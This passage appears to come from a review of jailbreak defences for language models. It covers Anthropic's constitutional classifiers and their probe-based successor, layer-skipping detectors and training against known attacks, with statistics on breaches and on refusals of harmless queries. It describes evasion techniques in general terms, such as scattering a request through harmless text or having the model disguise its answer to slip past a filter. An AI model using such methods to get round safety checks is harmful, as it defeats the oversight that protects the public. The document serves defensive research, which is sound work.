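*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a defence of this kind that Anthropic built. One classifier checked prompts and another checked answers, and both were separate from the model they protected. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about which content to allow. The answer classifier helped against both optimised suffixes and prompts that contain many examples of harmful answers, two attacks that may well affect the model differently.

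According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this defence cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased computing costs by 23.7% and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses in the original design. Some attackers got a request past the prompt classifier by scattering pieces of it through harmless text. Others had the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the prompt. Both are failures of the filter rather than of the model's refusal, so adding a filter introduces new kinds of failure, however many mechanisms the model's own jailbreaks have.

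To fix these weaknesses, the researchers replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the prompt. This made the filter harder to fool but also more expensive, so they added a cheap check in front of it. The final system works in three steps:

1. A linear probe reads the activations of every layer while the model writes its answer. It averages its scores over recent tokens, so one odd token is unlikely to trigger it.
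2. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier reads the exchange. This happened with about 5.5% of real traffic.
3. The system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's and blocks the answer if the total is too high. For example, scores of 3 and −1 give 1.65 − 0.45 = 1.2.

Paid attackers tried to get each version to give detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a serious breach when a single attack got answers to more than five questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

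| System | Computing cost, relative to the original design | Serious breaches per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The extra compute required fell sharply, to roughly 1% for the final system on Claude Opus 4 traffic, according to Anthropic. In the newer comparison, refusals of harmless queries fell by only about a third, from 0.073% of traffic with the original design to 0.05% with the final one, and the two intermediate versions refused less than the final one. Anthropic reports an 87% drop because it starts from the 0.38% refusal rate in the 2025 tests.

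The improvement in security is less certain, because serious breaches were so rare. Attackers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system and achieved one. If it had been no better than the version with two classifiers, we would expect 1.7 breaches, and there would be a 48% chance of seeing at most one. Even if it had been no better than the original design, that chance would be about 12%. (These figures treat the attempts as independent, which they weren't, since attackers learn as they go.)

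No attacker found a universal jailbreak for the final system, meaning here one that got answers to all eight questions in that much detail. Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

Attacks that disguise both the request and the model's answer can also make the model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 with difficult science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other. So a jailbreak that gets past the filter may produce a less useful answer, though the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

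We can infer little from these results about how many mechanisms jailbreaks have. The classifiers would work equally well whether the model's refusal always failed at the same step or at three different ones, provided the harm was visible in the exchange. The probe depends more on the model's internals, since it can only detect harm that the activations still represent. It has an advantage over a probe that reads only the prompt, because the model's harm signal can recover once the model starts writing a harmful answer. In Chua and colleagues' experiments, this signal recovered less for computer code than for role-play, so a probe might detect code attacks less reliably.

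Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of the probe and the classifier were more independent of each other than the errors of two classifiers. They also found that combining the probe with the classifier worked better than using either alone, even though both act at the same point in the process.

### Detecting the attack instead of the harm

The probe in Anthropic's system looks for harmful content. A detector can also look for signs that a prompt is a jailbreak, but it then depends much more on which attacks its developers knew about.

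In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) compared activations on ordinary prompts and jailbreaks in eight models. For each layer, they reduced the activations to 20 patterns and trained a simple classifier to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. The classifiers were accurate in all eight models, even at early layers.

They then used the classifiers as a defence for a version of Llama 3.1 8B. Whenever a layer's classifier gave a jailbreak probability above 0.7, the model skipped that layer. This blocked 78 of 100 jailbreaks and disrupted 6 of 100 ordinary prompts. Skipping only the attention part of each layer blocked 61 jailbreaks and disrupted 8 ordinary prompts.

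Kadali and Papalexakis counted garbled or cut-off text as a successful block, as well as refusals, so some of the success may come from damaging the model's ability to write. They also chose a version of Llama with its refusal already removed, so that any protection would come from their method. The prompts had no refusal to get around, so they were not jailbreaks in the strict sense, and the experiment doesn't show whether skipping layers repairs a refusal that a jailbreak has disrupted.

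The experiment also doesn't show how well the method would work against unfamiliar attacks. The jailbreaks used for training and testing came from the same collection. Most used role-play or told the model to ignore its rules, and none used optimised suffixes. Most of the 22 jailbreaks that still worked used personas or role-play, so the method missed some attacks even from a family it had been trained on. It could also have learned the wording of these attacks rather than why they succeed, the same problem that makes Kirch and colleagues' probes hard to interpret.

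### Training against known attacks

Developers can also train the model to refuse particular attacks. The model may learn to recognise the harmful request within the attack, which should help it refuse other attacks too, or it may learn only what the attack looks like. Maple and colleagues point out that a model trained to recognise the features of jailbreaks may reject harmless prompts that share those features, as Claude v1.3 apparently did with role-play.

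A model trained this way could give fewer unsafe answers when attacked than when not attacked, as the three larger models in the MLCommons benchmark did. Its score would look excellent, but an attacker could get around the training by using a format the model hadn't learned to reject.

Recent experiments suggest that narrow safety training protects poorly against unfamiliar prompts. Klerings and colleagues trained a model on safety examples that were all commands, and it often answered harmful requests phrased in other ways. Pan and colleagues trained a model against several jailbreaks, and it still answered many reworded jailbreaks. Neither experiment trained a model on some attack families and tested it on the rest, so they don't show how well training against role-play, for example, protects against encoding.

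Training can protect against attacks it doesn't target. For example, Qi and colleagues' remedy for shallow safety training also gave some protection against optimised suffixes, which weren't in the training examples. Like a filter on answers, this training acts at a stage that different attacks have to get past. It would probably give less protection against an encoded request that the model never recognises as harmful.

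Researchers could measure protection against unseen attacks by leaving one attack family out of training at a time and testing the model on it. Suppose training against role-play attacks alone cut the success rate of encoding attacks from 12% to 3%. This would suggest a shared weakness, unless the model had started refusing all encoded text, so they would also need to test it on harmless encoded requests. If the rate stayed at 12%, the two attacks might have different mechanisms, or the model might have learned only to spot role-play. A failure to transfer is therefore weaker evidence about mechanisms than a transfer that leaves responses to harmless requests unaffected.

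### One mechanism and the cost of a defence

If all jailbreaks shared one mechanism, a single fix might stop them all, but it might also make the model refuse too many harmless requests. Suppose a model refuses any request whose harm signal is 1 or above, and every jailbreak lowers that signal from 2 to 0.8. Lowering the refusal threshold to 0.8 would stop every jailbreak. But if 2% of harmless requests, such as questions about poisons in detective novels, score between 0.8 and 1, the model would now refuse those too. Out of a million harmless requests and 500 jailbreaks, the fix would prevent 500 harmful answers and cause 20,000 needless refusals.

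Steering has similar costs, since adding a refusal direction makes models refuse harmless requests and subtracting jailbreak vectors can reduce their general ability.

Even a low rate of false alarms affects many prompts when a model is widely used. The method that skips layers disrupted 6% of ordinary prompts, or 60,000 in every million. Anthropic's final system refused 0.05% of traffic, or 500 in every million. The difference is large enough to matter in practice, although the two figures come from very different tests and some of the traffic that Anthropic's system refused may have been harmful.

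Anthropic's system keeps refusals low partly by using two checks. The probe flags about 5.5% of traffic, which is far too much to refuse. The classifier then reads the flagged exchanges, and the system refuses fewer than one in 100 of them. A developer might want this arrangement even if every jailbreak worked the same way, because the probe needs less compute and can check all traffic, and the more accurate classifier can correct its mistakes.

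The system's narrow scope probably helps too. Cunningham and colleagues tested it on weapons that could cause mass casualties, which few people ask about. Hate speech and privacy come up more often in ordinary conversation, and it is harder to define exactly what a model should refuse on those subjects. A filter that covered every subject in the MLCommons benchmark might have to refuse many more harmless requests to be equally secure.

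The number of mechanisms behind jailbreaks doesn't determine how many defences a developer needs. One filter on answers might stop most jailbreaks even if they have several mechanisms, and a developer might need several checks to stop them at a reasonable cost even if they have only one. Knowing the mechanisms is most useful for deciding how to repair the model, since a filter leaves the original failure in place and anyone who runs an open model without the filter is still exposed to it.

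### Filters and the release of new models

Developers also have to decide whether their defences are good enough to release a model. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026. The pause is to last until the company has better internal systems for flagging harmful use, according to Crossmap News' *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them.

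The decision isn't evidence for either view of mechanisms. A filter may need improvement because it misses attacks, because it blocks too many harmless requests, or because a more capable model would make each miss more dangerous. All three problems could arise whether jailbreaks have one mechanism or several.
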